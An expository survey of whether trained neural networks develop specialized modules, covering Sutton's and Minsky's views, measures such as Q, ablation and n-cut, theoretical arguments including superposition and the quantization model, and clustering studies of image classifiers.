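# Emergent modularity and specialization inside trained neural networks

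## One training method and the question of what it builds

An artificial neural network is a large set of simple numerical units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Training starts with random weights and changes them little by little until the network does well on its examples. If parts of the network take on separate functions during training that no designer assigned to them, the result is called emergent modularity. The evidence is mixed on how far this happens in the large networks behind current language models.

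An older dispute about the nature of intelligence underlies this question. On the single-principle view, intelligence comes from one general method applied at sufficient scale. The best-known recent argument for something like this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton on seventy years of AI research. Sutton argued that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built in their own knowledge of the domain, then lost to simpler systems that relied on search, learning and more computation. He concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective".

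In *The Society of Mind*, Marvin Minsky (1986) had defended a very different picture, in which a mind is a great collection of simple specialized processes, which he called agents. Its power comes from "vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle". Singh (2003), in *Examining the Society of Mind*, traces the idea to a robot that Minsky, Seymour Papert and their students built at MIT in the late 1960s, which copied children's block structures it saw through a camera. They found that no single algorithm was enough even for this, and they ended up writing hundreds of little programs. Singh also stresses that Minsky's agents differ in kind. Each may rest on a different type of process, with its own way of representing knowledge and drawing inferences, so many copies of one mechanism, each holding different facts, would not be a society in Minsky's sense.

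The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they can be about different things. Sutton's thesis is about how a system acquires knowledge. He sounds rather close to Minsky about what the system ends up containing. He called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and wanted researchers to build only the methods that can find this complexity. So a network could fit the single-principle view in how it trains and Minsky's view in what it learns. One method could also build one large undivided mechanism, which would be consistent with Sutton's essay too.

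### How far training is one principle

A language model trains first on next-token prediction, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that in fact came next, added up over the text:

loss = − Σ log P(token *t* | all tokens before *t*)

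If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss; at a probability of 0.01, it adds 4.6. Gradient descent then calculates, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. It adjusts every weight to reduce the same loss, and nothing in the rule divides the network into parts.

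Two further kinds of training usually follow. In supervised fine-tuning, the procedure runs again on example answers to instructions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* that RL can follow the same principle as the earlier stages. If the model gives eight answers to a prompt and two are correct, each correct answer gets a weight of 4 (one divided by the pass rate of 2/8) and each wrong answer a weight of 0. The update is then ordinary likelihood fitting, as in next-token prediction, on the model's own correct answers. Pretraining, fine-tuning and RL then apply one rule to different data. The derivation covers suitable RL objectives with rewards scaled between 0 and 1, and the experiments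 mostly used a single such objective, so the paper does not show that every RL method in use reduces to this rule.

Even if training reduces to a single rule, people make many choices around it. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes these choices in unusual detail for a family of six open language models. For three of the models, the team took the number of layers, the widths and the attention configuration from existing models of similar size. It chose the mixture of training text by predicting benchmark scores at full scale. The largest model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then on about 1.9 trillion more carefully curated ones in four stages. The team then made five copies of the model, trained each by RL on a different kind of work, such as search or scientific reasoning, merged their weights into one model, and fine-tuned the result.

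The phrase "one training method" accurately describes the rule that changes the weights, but it only loosely describes the whole training process. If a trained network has one part for code and another for prose, gradient descent may have made the split, but people decided how much code to include in the training data and when. In some designs, people also build in the divisions. Mixture-of-experts models, for example, send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks.

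### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. At each position in the text, the model keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two main components, a set of attention heads and an MLP block. Attention heads move information between positions. In "the keys to the cabinet are", for example, the verb agrees with "keys" and not the nearer "cabinet", and an attention head can carry the plural forward. The MLP block is a feed-forward network of many neurons that works on each position separately. Roughly, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, passes it through a non-linear function, and adds a fixed pattern back to the stream in proportion to the result.

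The 7-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon* has 36 layers, each with 32 heads and an MLP block of 12,288 neurons, for a total of 1,152 heads and about 442,000 neurons. Its residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide.

"Unit" here means any part that a study counts, whether a neuron, a head, a whole MLP block or something more abstract. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) compare the study of artificial networks with neuroscience, and they list finding a suitable unit of analysis among the main technical difficulties. A network can represent more properties of its input than it has neurons, which is called superposition. A single neuron may then serve several unrelated purposes, and a study that counts neurons can miss a division that exists at another level.

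### Structure and function can come apart

From here on, a module is a set of units that one can describe, remove or reuse with little effect on the rest. Two measurable properties help determine whether a network has modules. Structural modularity is the degree to which connections are dense within groups of units and sparse between them. Functional specialization is the degree to which a unit or group matters for some tasks and not for others.

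The usual measure of structural modularity, *Q*, takes the share of connections that fall inside groups and subtracts the share one would expect if the connections were random. For two equal groups with full connections inside each and a fraction *p* of the possible connections between them, it comes to

*Q* = (1 − *p*) / 2(1 + *p*)

so that *Q* is 0 when everything connects to everything and 0.5 when the groups have no contact at all. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, used this set-up to ask whether structure brings function with it. They trained pairs of small recurrent networks, each of which received its own image of a handwritten digit, on a task that required the two to exchange roughly one bit of information. At *Q* above 0.4, which means that fewer than about 11% of the possible cross-connections exist, the two halves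 still showed only weak specialization. It rose sharply only as *Q* came close to its maximum.

The reverse case is easy to construct. Take a layer of 200 neurons, each with connections of similar size to every input and every output. One input is +1 during task 1 and −1 during task 2. Half of the neurons have a large positive weight on this input, which makes them inactive in task 2, and the other half have an equally large negative weight, which makes them inactive in task 1. A map of connection strengths shows no groups, but removing the first half of the neurons destroys performance on task 1 and doesn't affect task 2. Studying the wiring therefore cannot settle what the parts of a network do, because they can divide by function without leaving a trace in the wiring.

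One older standard for how separate a system's parts might be is "near-decomposability", which the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon described in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). His example is a well-insulated building with fairly good walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the temperatures start out uneven, each room settles to its own temperature within hours, almost regardless of the others, but the rooms take days to even out with one another. In general, the parts of such a system behave almost independently in the short run, and in the long run each depends on the others only in an aggregate way. Near-decomposability comes in degrees, and Simon thought it common in nature.

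The philosopher Jerry Fodor set a much stricter standard for modules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists the nine features by which Fodor characterized a mental module in 1983, among them speed, a restricted subject matter and a characteristic pattern of breakdown. He did not require all nine, but he treated informational encapsulation as more or less essential. An encapsulated module cannot draw on information stored elsewhere in the mind. Visual illusions are the standard example. The two lines in the Müller-Lyer figure still look unequal after the viewer has measured them and knows that they match. Fodor thought that perception and language worked this way and that general reasoning did not.

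A transformer's design provides little encapsulation, since every layer reads from a stream to which all earlier layers have added. A part could still learn to ignore most of that stream. Finding Simon-like modules in a language model would not be evidence of Fodor's kind, and failing to find Fodor's kind would not show that the network is undivided.

### Reading modularity off a table

An invented example shows how the common measurements work. A small network does addition and translation, and a researcher has picked out two groups of 100 neurons, A and B. The researcher ablates one group at a time, removing its activity or replacing it with a neutral value, and records how many percentage points of accuracy each task loses. The researcher also tests the 200 neurons one by one to see which matter for each task. Here are the results for three versions of the network.

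| Version | A removed: loss in addition | A removed: loss in translation | B removed: loss in addition | B removed: loss in translation | Neurons that matter for addition / translation / both | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 40 | 1 | 2 | 38 | 100 / 100 / 0 | 0 |
| Fully shared | 30 | 29 | 31 | 30 | 200 / 200 / 200 | 1 |
| Partly shared | 35 | 12 | 10 | 33 | 120 / 120 / 40 | 0.2 |

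The separate network shows a double dissociation, in which damage to A harms addition but not translation, and damage to B harms translation but not addition. Both results are needed because the result for A alone could mean that addition is simply more sensitive to any damage. The result for B rules that out. Neurologists reason in the same way about patients who lose the ability to recognize faces or see colour but keep their other abilities.

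In the fully shared network, each group matters about equally for both tasks, so there is no dissociation. The partly shared network is harder to classify and probably the most common case. Removing A hurts addition about three times as much as translation, and removing B does roughly the opposite, so the groups clearly differ. But a 12-point loss in translation is still harm, so whether this counts as a double dissociation depends on a threshold the researcher sets.

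Overlap in the last column is the Jaccard index, the number of shared neurons divided by the number that matter for either task. In the partly shared network it is 40 / 200 = 0.2. Whether that is high depends on the overlap expected by chance. Two random sets of 120 neurons from a layer of 200 would share 72 on average, an overlap of about 0.43, so 0.2 is well below chance. In a layer of 2,000 neurons, they would share only about 7, an overlap of about 0.03, and 0.2 would be strong evidence of sharing.

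Ablation can also mislead about causes. Béna and Goodman cite neuroscience research showing this for experiments with one lesion at a time, including double dissociations. It can happen because of redundancy, for example. If A and B each hold a complete copy of the adding mechanism, removing just one won't impair addition, and the table would suggest that neither group is involved in it.

### Three tests

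Minsky's view, applied to a trained network, breaks into three claims, and a network could satisfy one of them without the others.

1. **Are there specialized parts?** Ablation and overlap speak to this directly, provided that there is a comparison with chance and that the damage is not just general.

2. **Do the parts work in different ways?** Neither measurement in the table can answer this. In the separate network, A might hold a table of sums and B a table of word pairs, and both might be doing the same kind of lookup. That would be specialization in content only. Minsky's claim needs something like a lookup in one place and a step-by-step procedure in another, and to find that out a researcher has to work out what each part computes.

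3. **Do the parts act with some independence?** Minsky described agents as "partially autonomous", each able to communicate only with certain others. Singh contrasts this with a remark that Allen Newell, another founder of AI, made in 1962: a problem solver should be "a single personality", with one context that it takes wherever it goes. On its face the residual stream looks more like Newell's single context than like Minsky's restricted channels, since every part reads from it and writes to it. But a part that in practice uses only a narrow slice of the stream could still be close to independent in Simon's sense, and only measurement can show how narrow the slices are.

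## Why training might or might not produce specialized parts

Some theoretical arguments suggest that a trained network will have specialized parts, and others suggest that its parts will be heavily shared. Few are directly about language models. Some are mathematical results about networks simple enough to solve on paper, some come from computer simulations of evolution, and some rely mostly on a comparison with biology. The arguments also predict different kinds of parts. For example, a reason to expect a network to split by task is not always a reason to expect it to split by type of computation.

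### Interference between tasks

Two tasks that use the same weights can get in each other's way during training. Suppose that tasks 1 and 2 share two weights. For each task, the gradient is a pair of numbers, one per weight, that measures how fast the task's loss rises as the weight increases. Let the two gradients be

*g*₁ = (3, 1) and *g*₂ = (−2, 1)

Gradient descent moves the weights against the gradient, so a small step of size η for task 1 changes them by −3η and −η. The change in each task's loss is approximately the sum of each weight change times that task's gradient for that weight. Task 1's loss therefore falls by about 10η (3 × 3η + 1 × η). Task 2's loss rises by about 5η, because the change in the first weight adds 6η and the change in the second subtracts η.

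Language models train on all their tasks together, so a more realistic update follows the sum of the two gradients, (1, 2). Task 1's loss then falls by 5η, and task 2's loss doesn't change. With a separate pair of weights for each task, the losses would fall by 10η and 5η. Separate weights are therefore better when tasks conflict, but sharing is better when they agree. For example, if *g*₂ were (2, 1), every step for task 1 would also help task 2.

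The conflict follows from calculus, but it is harder to say whether training would respond by building separate parts. Gradient descent reduces the current loss and has no term that rewards a layout for making later learning easier. Inactive neurons could still produce this separation. With ReLU, a common non-linear function, a neuron outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative, and an input that leaves a neuron at zero doesn't change that neuron's weights. If different neurons are active for the two tasks, their updates no longer conflict. This requires enough neurons for both tasks, so the argument is weaker for a network with few neurons to spare.

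Some evidence that interference leads to modules comes from simulated evolution. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010) simulated networks of genes that regulate one another's activity, and selected them for producing new patterns of gene activity in a particular body structure or environment. Modularity increased as a by-product, which they took as a sign that it evolves because it reduces interference between groups of genes. This is only an analogy for neural networks, because mutation and selection work very differently from gradient descent.

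### Goals that change but share sub-goals

In 2005, the biologists Kashtan and Alon proposed that modules arise when an environment's goals keep changing but are always built from the same sub-goals. In a typical simulation, logic circuits evolve to compute "exactly one of *x* and *y* is true, AND exactly one of *w* and *z* is true", and every 20 generations the AND changes to an OR, or back again. With a constant goal, evolution usually produces compact circuits without modules, such as one with 10 logic gates. One example evolved under the changing goal has 11 gates in three modules, one for each "exactly one" condition and a third that combines the results. After a switch, evolution only has to rewire the third module. Their explanation is that the changes guide evolution towards a region of possible networks where good solutions to all the goals lie close together.

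Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) solved a version of this exactly in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*. Their system has two inputs and two outputs, connected by four weights. Its fitness depends on how close the outputs come to the target, minus a small penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Goal 1 is to turn the input (1, 1) into the output (1, 1), which works whenever the two weights into each output add up to 1. Setting all four weights to 0.5 gives the smallest penalty, because the squares then add up to 1. In the modular solution, each output depends only on its own input, so two weights are 1, two are 0, and the squares add up to 2. Keeping the goal constant therefore leads to a system in which every input connects to every output.

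Goal 2 is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1). On its own, it also has a non-modular best solution, with weights of 0.5 and −0.5 into the first output. To satisfy both goals, the two weights into the first output must have a sum of 1 and a difference of 1, so they must be 1 and 0. When the goals alternate, the weights move towards the solutions of each goal in turn and end up at the modular solution, the only one the goals share. If the goals stop alternating, the weights drift back to 0.5.

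When the switching is very fast, Kashtan and colleagues could replace the alternating goals with their average. This is close to how language models train, since each update mixes many kinds of text, so the tasks don't have to alternate. But the result is exact only for a linear system in which the two goals together allow a single solution. A large network has very many settings that fit its training data about equally well, and the proof gives no reason to expect training to find the modular ones. The changing goals also have to share sub-goals. In the earlier simulations, random changes of goal usually disrupted the search and produced no modules.

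How weights change may matter as much as the goals. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) found in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* that mutations that add random numbers to the connections do not lead to modularity, except in special situations. Gradient descent also changes weights by adding to them, though the amounts are not random.

### A cost on connections

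Animals benefit from short brain wiring because they must grow and maintain each connection and spend energy sending signals along it. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested whether pressure to shorten connections could produce modules without any change of goal. They evolved small networks to decide whether an eight-pixel image had a certain kind of pattern in both its left and right halves. In 50 runs, they selected networks for accuracy alone. In another 50, they also selected for a lower total squared length of connections, though they applied this second objective only a quarter of the time.

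After 25,000 generations, the modularity measure *Q* was 0.42 with the cost and 0.18 without it. The left and right inputs ended up in different modules in 56% of the runs with the cost and in none of the runs without it. The median network was 100% accurate with the cost and 98% accurate without it. When the task changed from "both halves" to "either half", the networks with the cost adapted in 3 generations, while those without it took 65.

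Clune and colleagues also searched for the most accurate network at every combination of connection cost and modularity. They found perfectly accurate networks throughout the range, including many with high connection costs and no modules, which is why selection for accuracy alone didn't produce modules. Gradient descent could also fail to produce them if modular and non-modular networks can reach the same loss.

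The penalty on connections raised *Q* even on a task that needs information from all eight pixels at once, though by less. So such a penalty can produce structural modularity that the task doesn't require.

These results do not carry over easily to language models, because ordinary training does not directly penalize connections between distant units. The neurons in an MLP block have no location, so shuffling them along with their weights does not change the function the network computes. A late layer can also read what the first layer added to the residual stream as easily as what the previous layer added. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) notes more generally that networks are trained mainly on the basis of their inputs and outputs, "without regard for their internal mechanisms".

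Many training runs include weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step. Its effect resembles that of the squared penalty in Kashtan and colleagues' model, which favours two weights of 0.5 (total penalty 0.5) over a single weight of 1 (total penalty 1). A fixed penalty per connection would instead favour the single weight, because it uses one connection rather than two.

Researchers can add such a penalty on connections to gradient-based training. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) reports that penalizing connections in reinforcement-learning networks for navigation led to separate modules for movement along the two axes. Increasing the penalty further eventually made the reward collapse. Language models separate some domains without such a penalty, so it can't be the only route to specialization.

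### Shared pathways learn faster

Learning speed is one reason to expect training to produce parts that many tasks share. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) studies networks that are linear except for gates that turn whole pathways on or off for each input. In its main example, a network handles *M* kinds of input and *M* kinds of output, and each task connects one kind of input to one kind of output, so *M* = 10 gives 100 tasks. The network can reach zero error either with a separate pathway through its hidden layers for each task or with one pathway that all 100 share.

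Separate and shared pathways learn at different speeds. If *P* tasks use a given hidden pathway, its hidden weights learn at a rate proportional to *P*/*M*², and the weights on either side of it at a rate proportional to √*P*/*M*². With *M* = 10, both rates are 0.01 for separate pathways (*P* = 1), while the rates for one shared pathway (*P* = 100) are 1 and 0.1. The shared pathway learns faster because every task updates its weights in the same direction. If one network contains both kinds of pathway, they learn from the same error, and the most widely shared pathway comes to dominate.

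This mathematical result is exact, but it depends on strong conditions. The researchers specify the gates for each input, so the theory does not explain how a network would learn to route inputs correctly. Every task in the example also requires the same underlying mapping, so the tasks never conflict as *g*₁ and *g*₂ do above. The starting weights must also be small. When Saxe and colleagues started with large weights, each kind of input kept its own random representation, and the network failed on input-output combinations it had not seen in training. With small starting weights, training on about 40% of the combinations was enough for the network to handle the rest. They found the same pattern in tasks built from two standard image datasets, one with 1,600 combinations and the other with 10,000.

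On this account, a language model probably wouldn't have a separate part for each task. It would more likely have a common core, with specialized parts that convert different inputs into a shared format and turn the results into different outputs. The race could still produce specialization inside the core. On a small task that no linear network can solve, an ordinary ReLU network developed four functional types of hidden neuron, and its learning curve closely matched that of a gated network with four pathways, one for each possible input.

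### Skills learned one at a time

As language models grow, their average loss falls smoothly, roughly as a power of their size, although particular abilities can appear quite suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an explanation for both. They suppose that prediction depends on a long list of discrete skills, or "quanta", each of which a network has either learned or not. Networks learn the most frequently useful skills first. The usefulness of the *k*-th skill is the probability *p* that a random piece of text requires it, and this falls off as a power of *k*:

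*p*ₖ ∝ *k*^−(α + 1)

After a network has learned *n* skills, the loss that remains comes from all the skills after the *n*-th. Adding up their probabilities gives

loss − lowest possible loss ∝ *n*^−α

If each skill takes up about the same number of weights, the number of learned skills, *n*, is proportional to network size, and the loss follows the same power law in network size. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 on Pythia, a family of open language models. With that exponent, halving the reducible part of the loss takes about 4,200 times as many skills.

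The mathematical derivation rests on conjectured assumptions. To check that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 subtasks, each of which was to determine whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd number of ones. Some subtasks came up far more often than others, and the networks learned each one fairly abruptly, roughly in order of frequency. The average loss fell smoothly because it combined hundreds of these abrupt improvements.

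The results for real language models were less clear. On most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes instead of just one. Michaud and colleagues take this as a sign that most tokens depend on several skills, but they acknowledge that it might be simpler to model learning as smooth. They call their assumption that everything a network learns is discrete "probably our riskiest".

Michaud and colleagues also looked for the skills directly. For 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly, they calculated the gradient of the loss and grouped tokens with similar gradients, on the theory that similar gradients indicate a shared mechanism. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The sizes of the groups fell off with a slope of about −1.24, compared with the −1.08 predicted by their theoretical model. They put the uncertainty at 0.2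 or more, so this is weak support for the model.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the original model usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls with more training steps. Its alternative, the "Domino model", assumes an optimizer that adapts its step size, so the time needed to learn *n* skills is proportional to *n*. This seems to fit published results better. However, if the usefulness of skills falls off exactly as 1/*k*, both models predict no power-law improvement with size, contrary to what researchers observe. The paper proposes a third model for this case.

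Michaud and colleagues define a quantum as an "indivisible computational module" and compare quanta to Minsky's agents. But the formula for the loss depends only on whether the network has learned each skill, not on where in the network the skill is. A network that spread all 500 subtasks over the same neurons would produce the same loss curve. The model therefore supports the idea that networks learn many separate skills, but it only indirectly supports the idea that they have separate parts.

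### Superposition

The best-developed argument against tidy modules starts from the premise that a network can have fewer neurons than features to represent. A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a dog's ear in an image. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of features into a narrower layer and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only as many of the most important ones as the narrower layer had neurons. When they were rarely active, it stored more features than that layer had neurons, with some errors in the reconstruction.

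The simplest case has one neuron and two features, *a* and *b*, each either 0 or 1. The neuron can store *h* = *a* − *b*. The network then recovers *a* from a positive *h* and *b* from a negative *h*, using ReLU to cut off the wrong sign. The reconstruction is perfect if only one feature is active, but if both are active, *h* is 0 and the network loses both.

How much this matters depends on how often both are active. If each is active on 1% of inputs and they are independent, they collide on

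0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 0.01% of inputs. A collision costs a squared error of 2, so the average cost of sharing is 0.0002. If the network instead gave the neuron to *a* alone, it would miss *b* on 1% of inputs, at an average cost of about 0.01. Sharing is about 50 times cheaper. If both features are active half of the time, the result is reversed. Sharing costs 0.5, and it's better to drop *b* and always guess 0.5, which costs 0.25.

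The same arithmetic favours placing unrelated features together. If *a* and *b* always occur together, still on 1% of inputs, sharing gives an error of 0.02, which is worse than dropping one of them. If they never occur together, sharing adds no error. Elhage and colleagues saw this when they trained a network with only 10 dimensions on two sets of 10 features, where the features in each set always occurred together. The network kept the features within each set apart and overlapped the two sets. By analogy, one would expect an image network to represent "fur" and "ears" separately, while "fur" might share neurons with "windows". A module for animals would need nearly the opposite arrangement, with fur and ears in one group of neurons and windows in another.

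Sharing has limits. If 100 independent features used the same neuron, each active on 1% of inputs, then whenever one was active, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one other was too. In the toy networks, a feature typically overlapped with only a few others.

Elhage and colleagues solved some of the smallest cases exactly, but most of their evidence comes from experiments on artificial data, and they say that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Later work has mostly mapped the same toy network in more detail. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) makes all features equally important and finds that, before the network represents them all, there is an intermediate phase in which features overlap but some are still left out. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes superposition as compression, with little interference between features at low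 compression and a lot at high compression. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that changing the weight decay changes the degree of superposition, so the amount of sharing depends partly on a setting that developers choose.

In that paper's networks, which had 1,000 possible features, more frequent features also tended to be better represented, and most features were either almost fully present or almost absent. This is similar to the quantization model, in which networks learn discrete skills in order of frequency. But these networks had far fewer neurons than features, so a network can learn distinct abilities one by one without having separate neurons for each.

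Superposition is therefore a stronger argument against modules made of neurons than against specialization in general. In the two-feature example, ablating the neuron destroys both features, and counting the neurons each feature uses would show complete overlap. But setting only the positive values of *h* to zero would remove only *a*, and setting only the negative values to zero would remove only *b*, which is a double dissociation inside a single neuron. The same could be true at a larger scale, for example if each expert in a mixture-of-experts model had several unrelated specialties.

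## Clustering studies of connections and activity

Researchers can look for modules without deciding in advance what the modules might do. They use an algorithm to divide a trained network into groups of neurons, then test whether the groups differ from what chance would produce. Some studies group neurons that are strongly connected to one another, which tests for structural modularity. Others group neurons that have similar activity, which comes closer to testing for functional specialization.

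### Turning a network into a graph

To cluster a network by its connections, researchers first convert it into a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) with weighted links (edges) between them. For a simple feed-forward network, the conversion has three rules:

1. Every neuron becomes a node, including the inputs and outputs.
2. Two neurons in neighbouring layers get an edge, and its weight is the absolute value of the network's own weight between them. Connections of 0.8 and −0.8 both become edges of 0.8.
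3. All other pairs of neurons get no edge.

The second rule drops the sign, so this graph couldn't show the division in the earlier example of 200 neurons, where the two halves differed only in the sign of one weight.

The next thing needed is a score for any proposed division into groups. The usual choice is the normalized cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σ (weight of the edges that leave group *i*) / (volume of group *i*)

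The volume of a group is the sum of its neurons' total edge weights, so an edge inside the group counts twice and an edge that leaves it counts once. Each term in the n-cut is therefore the share of a group's connection weight that goes to other groups, and a low n-cut means the groups are well separated. Dividing by volume also discourages the algorithm from cutting off one weakly connected neuron, since all of that neuron's edges would leave its group and it would add the maximum of 1 to the score.

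Take six neurons in three layers of two, *a*₁ and *b*₁, then *a*₂ and *b*₂, then *a*₃ and *b*₃. Let every connection between two *a* neurons or two *b* neurons have an absolute weight of 0.8, and every connection between an *a* and a *b* a weight of 0.2. There are four of each. The *a* neurons have volumes of 1, 2 and 1, which add up to 4, and the same is true of the *b* neurons. The edges between the two groups have a total weight of 0.8, so

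n-cut = 0.8/4 + 0.8/4 = 0.4

Separating the first layer from the other two gives 2/2 + 2/6, or about 1.33, which is much worse. If all eight weights were 0.5, the division into *a* and *b* would score 1, and no other division into two groups would score better.

Checking every possible division is hopeless for a network with a thousand neurons, so researchers use an approximation called spectral clustering. Imagine giving each neuron a number, then replacing it with the weighted average of its neighbours' numbers. For certain choices of numbers, called eigenvectors, this multiplies every number by the same factor. In the example, give each *a* neuron +1 and each *b* neuron −1. The average for an *a* neuron is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, and for a *b* neuron it is −0.6, so the factor is 0.6. A factor near 1 means that neighbours mostly have similar numbers, which happens when groups have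 few connections between them. (Giving every neuron the same number has a factor of exactly 1, but it doesn't separate anything.)

The researcher chooses the number of groups, *k*. The algorithm finds the *k* eigenvectors with the highest factors, uses their entries as each neuron's *k* coordinates, and groups neurons that lie close together. In the example, 1 − 0.6 gives 0.4, which equals the n-cut. In less symmetrical networks, the same calculation gives only a lower limit on the n-cut of the best two-way division.

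### Trained networks and their shuffled copies

In *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), Daniel Filan, Shlomi Hod, Cody Wild, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell applied this method to small image classifiers with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. After ordinary training, they continued to train each network while pruning away 90% of its weights. They chose pruning because pressure to reduce connections plausibly produces modules in biology, an effect Clune and colleagues had simulated. They then divided each network into four groups.

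With four groups, dividing the n-cut by four gives the average share of a group's connection weight that links it to other groups. Untrained networks scored between 2.3 and 2.45, so this share was about 60%. The trained and pruned networks mostly scored between 1.7 and 2.1, or roughly 43% to 52%. Filan and colleagues called these networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

An n-cut is hard to interpret on its own, partly because a network's division into layers lowers it. Suppose a network has eight layers of equal width with equal weights everywhere, and each group consists of two consecutive layers. A third of the connection weight of each end group goes outside the group, as does half that of each middle group. The n-cut is about 1.67, although the network has no structure apart from its layers. Researchers therefore need to compare a network with a baseline that has the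 same layers.

Filan and colleagues compared each trained network with 320 copies in which they had randomly shuffled the weights within each layer. A shuffled copy has the same layers, number of missing connections and weight sizes, but the weights connect different neurons. They trained ten networks for each setting, some with dropout, which sets randomly chosen neurons to zero during training. The datasets were handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10).

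| Dataset | Dropout | Average n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks with a lower n-cut than all 320 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST | Yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |

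The paper's main claim is that trained and pruned networks are often more modular than about 99.7% of random networks with the same sparsity and weights. Each network was compared with 320 shuffled copies, so this figure is the most extreme result the test allows, and it doesn't measure how modular the network is. The average difference from the shuffled copies was about 2% for MNIST without dropout and 14% for Fashion-MNIST with dropout. Five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout were less modular than all of their copies.

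Sparsity explains much of the drop in n-cut between untrained and trained networks. For Fashion-MNIST without dropout, the n-cut fell from roughly 2.4 to 1.88, but the shuffled copies were at 1.99. About three quarters of the fall therefore came from fewer connections and a different spread of weight sizes alone.

To help show where the modularity comes from, Filan and colleagues shuffled only the weights that had survived pruning, which kept the missing connections in place. The example networks they plotted, trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, were still more modular than these shuffled copies, and the copies were more modular than ones with all their weights shuffled. The second result suggests that pruning tends to remove connections between groups of neurons.

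In the second test, they trained networks on images of random noise with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks couldn't learn the labels and were no more modular than their shuffled copies. With only 3,000, the ten networks without dropout memorized all the labels, and every one had a lower n-cut than all 320 copies, with an average of 1.88 against 2.01. So gradient descent alone didn't produce the effect, and the networks had to learn something. But random labels contain no sub-tasks for a network to separate, so an n-cut below chance is not good evidence that a network has divided its problem into meaningful parts.

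Filan and colleagues later replaced this paper with two others, one about clustering and one about function. In his dissertation, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), Filan wrote that trained networks are typically more clusterable than untrained ones, and often more clusterable than random networks with the same distribution of weights. The word "often" is important because of the CIFAR-10 results.

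### Testing whether the groups do different jobs

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether groups found in this way have distinct functions. They studied image classifiers ranging from small digit classifiers to large networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They clustered each network in four ways, either by its weights or by how neurons' activity varied together across images, and either over the whole network or layer by layer. They compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

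A group of neurons counted as "important" if removing it lowered accuracy, and "coherent" if its neurons were associated with the same feature of the input. One test of coherence used an optimizer to create an image that excites the whole group as strongly as possible, on the theory that one image can do this only if the neurons detect related things. Another measured whether removing the group lowered accuracy much more on some image classes than on others.

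The results on importance depend on whether one looks at the most important groups or the typical group. Hod and colleagues combined the rankings of a network's groups into one number that is especially sensitive to groups that are more important than nearly all of their random counterparts. The number expected by chance is about 0.98. In removal tests on five kinds of network, each clustered in four ways, the number was above this level in all 20 cases. But it can exceed chance even when most groups are unusually unimportant. If three of ten groups were more important than all 19 of their random counterparts and the other seven were less important than all of theirs, the number would be about 1.12.

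A second measure, based on how much accuracy falls when the average group is removed, showed that something like this did happen. In 13 of the 20 cases, the average group mattered less than a random one. In a CIFAR-10 network clustered by its weights, removing the average group reduced accuracy only around half as much as removing a random group, although the first measure was 1.50. The large ImageNet network VGG-16 was the clearest exception, because its average group mattered more than a random one under all four methods.

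The evidence on coherence was also mixed. In most cases, the optimized images excited the groups more strongly than random groups. The response was about twice as strong for the CIFAR-10 networks clustered by activity, but seldom more than a fifth stronger elsewhere. Strong results for activity-based groups are not very surprising, since the method groups neurons that respond to the same images. But weight-based groups did about as well on ImageNet, even though the algorithm that found them used no information about the networks' activity.

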